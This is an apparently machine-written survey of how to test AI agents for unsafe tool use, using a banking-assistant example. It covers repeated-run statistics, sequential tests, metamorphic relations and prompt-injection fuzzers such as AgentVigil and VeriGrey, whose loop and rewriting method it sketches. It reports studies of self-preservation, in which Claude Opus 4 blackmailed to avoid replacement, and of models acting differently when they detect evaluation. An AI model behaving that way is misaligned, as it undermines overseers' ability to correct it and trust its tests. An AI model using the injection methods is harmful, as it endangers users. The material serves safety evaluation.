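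| Model | Unsafe in 1 run | Within 3 runs | Within 10 runs | 10 runs, if risk were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 6% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 22% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 35% | 51% | 93% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, running each combination once would have missed nearly three-quarters of those that failed at least once in ten runs. But the ten-run figures are far below those in the last column, so some combinations must fail often and many rarely or never. Repeating the same scenario therefore reveals less each time, and at some point the money is better spent on a new one. The simulated user also adapts to each reply, so part of the variation comes from the attack rather than the agent.

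Other tests varied by different amounts when repeated. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) ran six combinations of model and setting three times each, and the attack success rate had an average standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points. The paper attributes this entirely to the simulated attacker because the scoring is deterministic, but deterministic scoring doesn't rule out the model under test as a cause, only the judge. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), three runs of 60 cases gave a fairly stable overall attack rate, though the count still changed in 14 of 30 risk categories. An average over many scenarios takes far fewer runs to stabilize than the verdict on any one scenario.

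The reported result also depends on how a study combines its repeated runs. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports both the mean over three runs and the share of requests that succeeded in any of the three, because the second can be much higher. ASEval's figures for OpenClaw use the second method, counting a risk if it appeared in at least one of three runs. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) uses a third method, taken from τ-bench, which estimates the chance that all of *k* runs go well. If *c* of *n* recorded runs were safe, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* safe ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. An assistant that was safe on nine runs out of ten scores 90 per cent for one payment but 50 per cent (126/252) for five in a row.

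### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a verdict that takes this uncertainty into account. AgentAssay is a framework for checking whether an agent has got worse after a change. The tester sets a minimum pass rate, runs the agent *n* times, and computes a 95 per cent confidence interval around the observed pass rate *p*. A method for computing such intervals should capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 experiments. AgentAssay uses the Wilson interval, which behaves well with small samples:

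(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". Here that means there were too few runs, whereas for a single run it meant that evidence was missing from the trace. Bhardwaj's example has a minimum of 85 per cent and an agent that passes 90 per cent of its runs:

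| Runs | Passed | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6–95.7% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6–94.5% | inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1–93.4% | pass |

The last verdict is close, since 179 passes out of 200 would still have been inconclusive. A tester who looked only at the observed rate would have passed the agent after 50 runs, when the evidence was compatible with a true rate below 80 per cent.

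Comparing two versions of an agent takes more runs than checking one against a fixed standard, because both rates are uncertain. Reliably detecting a fall from 90 to 80 per cent takes about 215 runs of each version, by AgentAssay's formula. Smaller differences take far more. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the best and worst of their identical repeats of a 500-task set differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They recommend about nine repeats of the set per agent (4,500 runs) to detect a two-point difference between agents, and 36 repeats (18,000 runs) to detect a one-point difference. They measured success at programming, not safety, but the arithmetic is the same for any pass rate that varies as much.

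### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A fixed number of runs is wasteful when the agent is clearly good or clearly bad. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the tester check the evidence after every run and stop once there is enough for a verdict. AgentAssay applies this test to agents.

Suppose a pass rate of 0.90 is acceptable and 0.80 is not. The tester accepts a 5 per cent risk of failing an agent whose true rate is 0.90 and a 10 per cent risk of passing one whose true rate is 0.80. A running total starts at zero. Each run adds the logarithm of how much more likely its result would be at 0.80 than at 0.90:

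- a safe run adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118;
- an unsafe run adds ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693.

The agent passes when the total falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 and fails when it rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = +2.89. Testing continues while the total is between those limits. One unsafe run offsets almost six safe ones. Twenty safe runs in a row are enough to pass, and five unsafe runs in a row are enough to fail.

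A fixed one-sided test with the same error rates needs about 102 runs:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 1.282 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 101.2, rounded up

The expected length of the sequential test is the average total at stopping divided by the average step. If the true rate is 0.90, the average step is 0.90 × (−0.118) + 0.10 × 0.693 = −0.0367. The average total at stopping is 0.95 × (−2.25) + 0.05 × 2.89 = −1.99, which gives about 54 runs. If the true rate is 0.80, the same calculation gives 2.38 ÷ 0.0444, again about 54. The sequential test therefore roughly halves the work. (The figures that AgentAssay prints for this example are different and do not follow from its own formulas.)

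The saving holds only on average. An agent with a true rate of about 0.855, between the two targets, needs around 80 runs on average, and any single test can take more than 102. Testers therefore set a maximum and call the result inconclusive if they reach it. They can't get the same saving by repeatedly checking a fixed-size test and stopping when the result looks good, because each extra check adds another chance of error. Both kinds of test assume that runs are independent and that the agent stays the same. Bhardwaj notes that a provider may break these assumptions by returning stored replies or updating the model during the test.

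A pass rate of 90 per cent would be disastrous for a payment system. The sequential test needs at least 249 safe runs in a row to distinguish a pass rate of 99.9 per cent from one of 99 per cent with the same error rates. An unsafe run increases the number of safe runs needed by about 254.

### Harms too rare to see

Often the tester sees no unsafe runs. If the assistant's true unsafe rate were 1 per cent, the chance of *n* clean runs would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. So it takes 299 clean runs to say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the unsafe rate is below 1 per cent. (AgentAssay's two-sided interval is slightly stricter and would require 381.) At the same confidence, *n* clean runs put the upper limit on the unsafe rate at about 3/*n*. A limit of one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean runs, and one in a million takes about three million. Ten clean runs, which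 is more than many studies perform, only rule out unsafe rates above 26 per cent.

The calculation assumes a perfect oracle. If the oracle catches 90 per cent of unsafe runs, the number of runs needed without an alarm rises from 299 to 332. If it catches 20 per cent, the number rises to 1,497.

What the runs sample also matters. After 299 clean runs of the request to pay Dana, the tester has an upper limit on the failure rate for that request in that simulated bank. If the tester instead runs 299 randomly chosen requests once each and all are clean, the limit applies to the average failure rate over that kind of request, and one of them could still fail half the time. Neither result covers an attacker who tries something new.

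An agent can run far more often in deployment than in any test. An assistant that makes one unsafe payment in every 100,000 would probably make none during testing, but it would make about ten a day if it handled a million payments daily. For this reason, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that never appeared during development to become prominent in use. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the same point about one-in-a-billion failures, which would still occur if a billion people ran agents continuously.

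Plain repetition is a poor way to measure such rates. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that measuring an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 may take around a million samples, nearly all of them uninformative. Its alternative keeps the original model but examines incomplete replies and allocates more samples to those that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

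*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses importance sampling instead. The researcher samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration by giving each harmful output a weight:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

The sum of the harmful outputs' weights, divided by the total number of samples, estimates the original model's rate of harmful outputs. If half the altered model's outputs are harmful and each has a weight of 0.00002, the original rate is about 0.00001. The method fails if the altered model misbehaves in different ways from the original, because the samples then miss the harmful outputs the original would produce.

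*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability that repeated sampling produces the unwanted behaviour. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods, to forecast how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries rises. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of forecasting from direct estimates of a probability. A forecast depends on future queries resembling the sample. In the 2025 paper, the researchers hope this will hold for many risks, and they leave checks on the fit and estimates of uncertainty to future work. Attackers are an exception, since they look for unusual queries.

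All of this is harder for agents. Importance sampling needs the probability of every token the model produced, which providers of closed models often don't reveal, and the importance weights can become very uneven over a run with dozens of steps. Whether an agent makes an unsafe payment may also depend on a tool error or the contents of an inbox, which resampling the model's text won't explore.

### A failure found by search needs fresh runs

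Fuzzers look for rare failures, so they can flag an input that failed only by chance. Suppose a fuzzer rewords a message in the user's inbox in 100 ways and runs the assistant once on each version. Suppose also that the assistant pays a stranger on 1 per cent of runs, whatever the message says. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If a failure occurs, the fuzzer would report that version of the message as dangerous, even though it is no worse than the others.

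If one of 100 different messages misleads the assistant, that message may do so every time, or each message may have a 1 per cent chance of doing so. The two cases call for different repairs, and only fresh runs can distinguish them. Ten reruns of the message that failed would all fail in the first case, but in the second there is about a 90 per cent chance that none would.

The run that revealed the failure should not count towards the estimate, because the search selected it for failing. If one of 100 fresh runs fails, the Wilson interval for the unsafe rate is 0.2 to 5.4 per cent. If none does, the tester should still keep the original trace, in which the assistant paid a stranger, and report the failure as real but rare.

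Selection affects Larsen's estimate of how easily repeated attempts succeed. Among the 454 pairings of a model and a request that produced full compliance at least once in 20 replies, the median expected number of attempts before compliance was two. Because a pairing had to comply at least once to be included, its measured compliance rate could not be below 5 per cent, and Larsen did not collect fresh replies to check. Results also vary between whole searches. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* ran its automated attack search only once per model or agent because of the cost, so it is unknown how much a second search would have differed.

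### Many tests at once

If a suite tests 50 scenarios independently, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, an unchanged agent will trigger at least one alarm 92 per cent of the time. AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which orders the tests from smallest to largest p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/50, the next at most 0.05/49, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its limit, and only the tests before it count as failures. This keeps the risk of any false alarm at 5 per cent, but makes real regressions harder to detect.

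Testing more scenarios does not by itself increase the risk of false reassurance. If a suite passes only when all 50 scenarios have 299 clean runs, a scenario with an unsafe rate of 1 per cent or more has less than a 5 per cent chance of being passed as safe, however many others there are. The risk rises when someone picks out the good results. Among 100 scenarios that each fail 1 per cent of the time, about five will have 299 clean runs by luck, and a developer who lists those five as "shown to be safe" will be wrong about all of them. A team that tries 20 ineffective fixes and ships the first one to pass has the same problem. If each fix has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. As with the fuzzer's failure, the remedy is to test whatever the team selected with a new set of runs.

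### What the runs cost, and how well AgentAssay did

Bhardwaj puts the price of one complex run with a frontier model at $5 to $15. At that price, 299 runs of a single scenario cost about $1,500 to $4,500, and a suite of 50 costs about $75,000 to $224,000. Few teams could afford that for every change to an agent's instructions, so the most attractive part of AgentAssay is its claim to cut costs by a factor of 5 to 20 without weakening the statistical guarantees. (It also defines coverage measures and mutants for agents.)

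One of its methods is a "behavioural fingerprint", which turns each trace into 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what the run cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two versions. Because the fingerprint uses more of the trace than a pass-or-fail result does, the test may detect a change in fewer runs. But the change it detects may be harmless, such as an assistant starting to write shorter emails. The test could also miss a rare, harmful change, such as an assistant starting to pay a stranger in one run out of 200, because this would barely move the averages.

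The evaluation used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on shopping, customer support and programming tasks. According to the abstract, the sequential test cut the number of runs by 78 per cent, fingerprints had 86 per cent power to detect changes where pass/fail testing had no power, and the full system saved 100 per cent of the cost. The experiments give little reason to treat any of these figures as evidence about regressions.

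Every agent passed every run, so there was no fall in the pass rate to detect. Pass/fail testing therefore had zero "power", and reporting no regression was correct. The sequential test always stopped after 22 runs because an unbroken series of passes reaches the limit at the same point each time, so the 78 per cent saving is the best case. The fingerprints raised an alarm in 86 per cent of comparisons, but without a planted change to compare against, that figure can't be distinguished from a false-alarm rate. The paper also gives the figure as 79 per cent in another place, and reports the full system's power as 94 per cent in a table but 98 per cent in the text.

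The 100 per cent saving comes from analysing existing traces. That works for checking old runs against a new rule, but a new version of an agent has no traces yet, and the paper acknowledges that detecting a regression requires running the new version. The number of repetitions is also doubtful. The fixed-size baseline alone, with 100 runs in each of 250 repetitions, would have taken 25,000 runs, but the whole study had 7,605, so the repetitions must have shared data.

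The tasks were also tiny, with runs averaging between 106 and 561 tokens, depending on the model, whereas Bjarnason and colleagues' programming agents used about 426,000. Bhardwaj lists long tasks and deliberate manipulation among the settings the study left out, and a safety tester would most expect trouble in those two. Experiments with deliberately worsened agents, which would give the method a known change to detect, were still in preparation.

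## Can comparing related runs reveal unsafe behaviour?

The end-state check for the payment to Dana works because someone wrote down the one payment the bank should show afterwards. Doing this for thousands of requests would be slow. A metamorphic test instead compares two runs, so the tester needs to know only how they should relate. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out that the tester can define a relation once and use it to check any number of generated tests.

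Zheng and colleagues divide a metamorphic test into four steps. For the banking assistant they might be:

1. The tester picks an original request: "Pay Dana Reyes the £40 I owe for dinner and let her know."
2. The tester transforms it: "I owe Dana Reyes £40 for dinner. Please send it and tell her."
3. The assistant handles both requests, each time starting from the same accounts.
4. The tester compares the results. If one run paid Dana and the other paid a stranger, the relation has failed.

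### Four relations for the banking assistant

Some changes to a run should leave the assistant's behaviour the same, while others should change it in a specific way. The table gives two examples of each.

| Change to the original run | Payments in the second run |
|---|---|
| Reword the request | the same as before |
| Describe the four tools to the model in a different order | the same as before |
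| The user adds "Don't send anything yet, just tell me which account you'd use" | none |
| Replace Dana Reyes with Omar Haddad, whose account is H-208 | £40 to H-208 and nothing to D-417 |

The first two relations catch an assistant that responds to something irrelevant, and the last two catch one that ignores something relevant. Testers need both kinds, because an assistant that sent Dana £40 whatever the user wrote would always satisfy the first two. An assistant that never did anything would satisfy the first three and fail only the fourth, which changes the recipient.

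When the user withdraws permission in the second run, any payment in that run is wrong, whatever happened in the first. The first run is still useful because it shows that the assistant would otherwise have paid. Without it, a tester who saw no payment in the second run could not tell whether the assistant had obeyed the user or had failed to find Dana's account.

### Text, tool calls or end state

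The wording of the two final messages is the easiest thing to compare, but it is a poor guide to what the assistant did. "Done, Dana has the money" and "I've sent £40 to Dana Reyes and emailed her" can describe the same run, while "I've sent £40" and "I've sent £400" describe different payments but differ by only one character. Comparing the full lists of tool calls is too strict because they may differ in harmless ways. For example, one run may read the inbox before looking up Dana, and another may go straight to the payee list.

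*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) argues for comparing final states. Two task descriptions form a pair if they should leave the system in the same final state, whatever steps the agent takes and however it words its reply. Each relation consists of a function that transforms the task description and a statement of how the final states should compare. For most relations, that statement requires only that both runs reach the goal or both miss it.

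ReliabilityBench covers scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. Its transformations include synonyms, different date formats, reordered constraints, irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request. Each task has a predefined check of the final state, for example that a flight reservation is confirmed in the right passenger's name. These checks serve as the oracle, so the benchmark uses metamorphic relations only to generate variations, and then counts how many succeed.

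Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9 per cent on the original descriptions to 88.1 per cent on the more heavily altered ones. GPT-4o's fell from about 95 to 88.8 per cent. Both are old models. The Gemini figures are 155 and 141 successes in 160 runs, but those runs covered only 20 tasks, each run eight times at each level of alteration. Two tasks that became impossible after rewording could account for the whole drop. Half the runs also had deliberately introduced tool faults.

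The drop in success rate also doesn't show that rewording made the agents unsafe, because the rate counts harmless and potentially harmful failures alike. Some travel runs failed because the agent didn't supply payment details, which is unhelpful but harmless. Other agents closed support tickets they should have passed to a more senior team, which could matter if a ticket reported a danger.

Because an end state doesn't show blocked attempts, a tester could compare it together with the calls that could do harm:

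```
def conduct(trace, bank):
    attempts = sorted((c.account, c.amount)
                      for c in trace.calls("transfer_money"))
    emailed = sorted(c.to for c in trace.calls("send_email"))
    return bank.new_payments, attempts, emailed
```

This comparison leaves out the wording of the reply and the order of look-ups. It detects a transfer that the harness blocked, a second attempt to pay Dana, or an email to an outsider. It would miss account details in an email to Dana herself, so the text of outgoing messages needs a separate check.

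### What the method found in models without tools

Most of the evidence on metamorphic testing of language models comes from tasks that don't involve tools. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations, most of which required the output to stay the same. They implemented 36 of them in a tool called LLMORPH and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things.

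The relations failed in 18 per cent of tests on average, ranging from 14 per cent for GPT-4 to 21 per cent for Hermes 2. The three researchers checked more than 900 failures by hand and judged 62 per cent to be real faults and about 38 per cent false alarms. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all failures could differ. Their later description of the tool, *LLMORPH* (2025), reports false-alarm rates from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the relation and the task.

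In a real fault from that description, GPT-4o received a passage explaining that glaciers form in a cirque, and a question about which features glaciers form. The model correctly replied "unknown", because the passage did not contain the answer. After LLMORPH added some spaces to the input, the model replied "cirque". LLMORPH could detect the fault without knowing which reply was right.

The models in this study are now old, and the results are mainly of historical interest. A newer study, by de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested seven open models on 19 problems in subjects such as physics, economics and statistics. Despite the title, the models solved written problems and had no opportunity to take a harmful action. The eight relations were:

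- leaving the problem unchanged;
- paraphrasing it;
- reordering its facts;
- expanding it;
- shortening it;
- presenting it as an academic exercise;
- presenting it as a business problem;
- adding a contrast with another scenario or a common misconception.

A small language model scored each answer by its similarity to a reference solution. De Zarzà and colleagues called a result stable if the score changed by less than 0.05 after the transformation.

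| Model | Stable results | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.6% | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 69.7% | 0.529 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 67.1% | 0.618 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 67.1% | 0.470 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5% | 0.441 |
| Hermes-4-70B | 50.7% | 0.667 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.0% | 0.445 |

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more robust, and that within a family, larger models are less robust. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. The larger model was stable less often in the Qwen3 family, but more often in the Hermes and gpt-oss families. The study also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off responses from models that write out long reasoning.

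Adding a contrast lowered the average score of every model, by between 0.09 and 0.45. However, de Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that this transformation does not strictly preserve the meaning of the problem, so a changed answer is weaker evidence of a fault than it would be after paraphrasing.

Xing, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the method directly to safety in *Safety Evaluation for Large Language Models with Metamorphic Testing*. Their benchmark, LLMSafetyChoice, has 11,911 multiple-choice questions about harmful content, in Chinese and English. They defined seven metamorphic relations and tested 11 models on the original questions and seven transformed versions, across eight categories of content in each language. They conclude that the transformations exposed safety weaknesses that the original questions did not. Multiple choice makes the answers easy to compare because the tester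 only has to check which option the model chose. But a model that recognises the safe option in a multiple-choice question may still do something unsafe when it has tools.

The language of a request should not affect safety either. An assistant that refuses to pay a stranger when asked in English should also refuse in Italian. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) found large gaps between languages in chat models that are now old, and English was not always the safer language. On prompts about propaganda, Llama 3.1 gave safe answers 55 per cent of the time in English and 96.5 per cent in German. On prompts about tax crime, Llama 3 gave safe answers every time in English but only 67.7 per cent of the time in Italian.

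*IndicSafe* (2026) measured the same problem across South Asian languages with a score based on entropy. The score is 0 if a model's answers to a prompt receive the same safety judgement in every language, and 2 if the answers are split evenly among the four possible judgements. Averages ranged from 0.51 for Grok-3 to 1.35 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both studies tested chat answers, so they don't show how often an agent's tool calls would change with the language.

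### When two runs differ by chance

Suppose the banking assistant pays a stranger on 10 per cent of runs, however the user words the request. A tester runs the original and the reworded request once each. The two runs disagree if exactly one of them is unsafe:

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18

The relation fails in 18 per cent of pairs, even though the rewording has no effect. In another 1 per cent, the relation holds because both runs are unsafe.

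18 per cent of pairs would also disagree if the original wording were perfectly safe and the new wording caused an unsafe payment on 18 per cent of runs. To distinguish the two cases, the tester has to count the unsafe runs for each version. They should be divided about evenly if the wording has no effect, but will all come from the new wording if only that version is dangerous.

For an agent, then, the relation should compare rates. A change that ought to make no difference passes if

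|unsafe rate on the original − unsafe rate after the change| ≤ margin

where the margin is the largest difference the tester is willing to accept. When the user withdraws permission, the corresponding rule is that the rate of payments must stay below a strict limit. When the user names someone else, the rate of payments to the wrong person must also stay below a limit, and the rate of correct payments must stay high.

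As with a single pass rate, the verdict depends on the whole confidence interval. Here, the interval for the difference between the two versions must fall within the margin. If the margin is five percentage points and the observed rate is exactly 10 per cent for both versions, each version needs 277 runs for the 95 per cent interval to fit, by the usual approximation.

Running the original twice as often and comparing the two halves of those runs shows how much results vary by chance. The unchanged problem in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* serves this purpose, but the study ran each version of each problem only once, at temperature 0.7, so it can't separate the effect of a rewording from chance on any single problem. Averages over the 19 problems are more informative, but the sample is still small.

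Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 tests that had failed nine more times. Only 28 per cent failed on all ten runs, and about 8 per cent never failed again. Because 62 per cent failed on at least six of the ten, the researchers concluded that inconsistency was not a major concern. That conclusion is too generous, because the ten runs include the original failure, which was the reason for choosing the test. The researchers also didn't rerun the tests that had passed, some of which would probably have failed on another try.

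### Transformations that change the meaning

In ordinary software, a transformation can be exact. A program that squares numbers must give the same result for 3 and −3, so different results reveal a fault. Changes to language are rarely this precise. Terragni notes that a paraphrase can shift the meaning and that a misspelling can produce a different word. If the tester rewords the request to pay Dana as "send Dana something for dinner", it no longer specifies an amount, so an assistant that pays £25 or asks a question has done nothing wrong.

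Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms in the LLMORPH study. In one case, the tool was supposed to misspell "capital" in a question about Chile, but it scrambled the word so badly that the question was hard to understand. Safety tests can have the same problem, so when a model seemed to stop refusing after a harmful request was reworded, Moshood and colleagues checked by hand whether the new request was still harmful.

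Repeating the test does not remove this kind of false alarm. In the LLMORPH study, 46 per cent of false alarms caused by faulty transformations recurred on all ten runs, compared with 21 per cent of genuine faults. A bad paraphrase remains bad however often the test is run, but a real fault in the model may appear only sometimes. If a failure recurs on every run, testers therefore need to check the input before attributing the failure to the agent.

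For the banking assistant, a few automatic checks would catch the worst paraphrases. The new request must still name Dana Reyes as the only payee, give the amount as £40, and ask for the payment now. LLMORPH lets testers attach conditions like these to a relation and reports which tests broke them. A person can then read a sample of the paraphrases that pass.

Terragni suggests that development teams start with five to ten relations suited to their own system and watch how the failure rate changes over time. Some false alarms then matter less. If the old and new versions of an agent are tested with the same bad paraphrases, these may add a similar number of failures to both, so a sudden rise would still stand out. The false alarms would still make the failure rate too high to report as the rate of unsafe behaviour.

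### Agents that are unsafe every time

If the assistant always pays the account named in a planted message, it will do so however the user phrases the request, so the paraphrase relation will hold and checking it won't reveal the unsafe behaviour.

The LLMORPH study gives some idea of how often comparing runs misses wrong answers, because its test questions came with correct answers. In about 27 per cent of tests the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, and in about 10 per cent the answer was wrong and the relation failed. The comparison therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers. Some of those answers were probably acceptable, since the task of naming relations often has several correct answers and the data listed only one. The relation also failed in about 11 per cent of tests where the original answer was right, often because the second answer had a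 fault that checking only the first would have missed.

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* also shows that a more stable model does not always give better answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable model, but its answers were less similar to the reference solutions than those of Hermes-4-70B, which was stable only half the time.

The best remedy is to check each run separately as well as compare the two. If the end-state check finds a payment to a stranger, the run is unsafe even if the other run made the same payment. Testers can also choose a transformation that removes the possible cause. For example, if the user has already named Dana as the person to pay, deleting an outsider's message should not change whom the assistant pays. If the payment to the stranger disappears when the message is deleted, the relation fails, which suggests that the message caused the payment.

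### Signs that the run is a test

An agent should behave the same whether or not a run looks like a test. For the banking assistant, the tester could compare a simulated bank that has obvious placeholders, such as "Test User 1" and "example.com", with one that has realistic names and transactions. If the agent makes unsafe payments more often in the realistic bank, the rate measured in the artificial bank is too low. This would undermine every method that relies on simulated environments, and more runs would not fix it.

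Models can often detect a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents than on chats.

Two other studies from 2025 suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues placed models in a fictional company where an agent could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. In one version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was being tested. This is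 a correlation, because the runs were grouped by what the model stated, and something else in its reasoning could have influenced both the statement and the blackmail.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues went further in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by looking for a causal effect of evaluation awareness in OpenAI models. They found that awareness of being evaluated made the models break rules covertly less often, and that lack of this awareness made them do so more often.

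A metamorphic test can compare how often an agent acts unsafely with and without a cue that it is being tested. This has an advantage over sorting runs by whether the model says it is being tested, because the tester controls the cue. Removing every cue is difficult, though. Realistic names and transactions are easy to add, but a convenient chance to do something terrible may itself look like a test, and the tester has to keep it to see whether the agent takes it.

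## Does fuzzing what an agent reads uncover unsafe tool calls?

A fuzzer tries many changes and keeps any that lead to a failure, whereas a metamorphic test makes one deliberate change. With the banking assistant, the obvious text to change is whatever outsiders can write, because anyone who can send the user a message can write text that the model will read. The tester plants an instruction in a simulated message, asks the assistant to pay Dana, and rewrites the message if the assistant ignores the instruction.

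### Why a language model does the rewriting

Random changes to characters rarely make an email dangerous. The assistant still pays Dana if the email has a few misspellings, and too many changes make the text meaningless. Developers also train models to ignore instructions unrelated to the user's request, so even a fluent message can fail to cause an unsafe tool call. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to write each new version, which keeps the text readable while changing its meaning.

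Nonsense text can also succeed as an attack if it is selected by a method better than chance. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared two kinds of automated search. One used the target model's gradients to choose tokens, which produced strings that no person would write. The other had a language model write and refine readable messages. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the gradient search succeeded 24.1 per cent of the time and the readable messages 45.2 per cent. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to the instability of the gradient method on a reasonable computing budget, so it does not prove that nonsense is inherently weaker. But computing gradients requires the model's weights, which most companies do not release.

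### From chatbots to AgentVigil

Early fuzzers of this kind tested chatbots. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes one called LLM-Fuzzer. LLM-Fuzzer picks a prompt from a pool of those people have used to get around a chatbot's restrictions, then uses a second model to rephrase, lengthen or shorten it, or combine it with another. A judge then checks whether the new prompt drew a harmful reply, and successful prompts join the pool.

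An agent is harder to fuzz because the attacker controls only a small part of what it reads and the model may take many steps before anything happens. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to agents with a black-box fuzzer, which can check whether an attack succeeded but has no access to the agent's internals. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites the messages. The fuzzer scores each new message by the share of tasks on which it succeeds, plus a bonus for succeeding where all earlier messages failed.

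AgentVigil arranges the messages in a tree, with each rewritten message attached to the one it came from, and uses a rule called UCB1 to choose which to rewrite next. In its standard form the rule is:

priority = average score + √(2 ln *N* ÷ *n*)

where *N* is the total number of trials and *n* is the number for that message. After 100 trials, a message that averaged 0.5 over 40 of them has a priority of 0.98, while one that averaged 0.2 over five has a priority of 1.56. The fuzzer tries the second, because five trials are too few to give up on it.

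On AgentDojo, with an agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini, hand-written attacks succeeded on 38 per cent of tasks and AgentVigil's attacks on 71 per cent. But AgentVigil's starting collection of messages already succeeded on 63 per cent, so the search added eight points. AgentVigil's messages also worked on 65 per cent of tasks that the search had not used. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran the agent, they worked on 3 per cent of the original tasks, compared with 12 per cent for the hand-written attacks.

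*AutoDojo* later compared its automated attack with four earlier ones, including AgentVigil, and gave each the same number of runs. Against an agent with no defences, AutoDojo's attack succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time, while the best of the other four succeeded 23.1 per cent of the time.

### VeriGrey's loop

Success alone is a poor guide when nearly every attempt fails. If one message in 1,000 works, a campaign of 100 runs has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing even one success. VeriGrey looks for an earlier signal in the trace. It records the sequence of tool calls in each run, and if no previous run produced that sequence, it keeps the message for further rewriting. Tool sequences take the place of the code branches that guide a conventional greybox fuzzer. (Whether they also measure how thoroughly a test suite has covered an agent is a separate question.)

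AgentDojo suits this kind of search well. It simulates a workplace with email and a calendar, a team messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. Each has marked places where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Every attacker goal has a hand-written check of the end state, so no LLM has to judge whether an attack succeeded. AgentDojo also tests whether an agent can achieve each goal when the user asks for it directly. Without this test, a failed attack might only mean that the agent could not do the task.

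A VeriGrey campaign takes one user request and tries to achieve every attacker goal in that environment. It starts with one message for each goal, all built from the same template, and runs the agent once on each to record the first tool sequences. The main loop then looks roughly like this:

```
while runs < 100 and goals_left:
    seed = choose(corpus)
    for _ in range(energy(seed)):
        message = rewrite(seed, user_request)
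        calls, bank = run_agent(user_request, message)
        if goal_reached(bank):
            found.append(message)
        elif calls not in seen:
            corpus.append(message)
        seen.add(calls)
```

A seed's "energy" is the number of times the fuzzer rewrites it before moving on. A seed gets one rewrite for reaching a new tool, one for a new transition from one tool to another, and one for a new overall sequence of tools. Reaching a new tool usually creates a new transition and a new sequence too, so the seed gets all three rewrites, while a seed that only rearranges familiar transitions into a new sequence gets one.

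The rewriting model receives the attacker's goal, the message that failed, the tool calls that followed and a guess at what the user asked for. It is instructed to relate the new message to the user's request, which Zhang and colleagues call "context bridging". The tool calls help show why the last attempt failed. An agent that carried on as normal had ignored the message, while one that started on the attacker's goal and got stuck may have needed clearer instructions.

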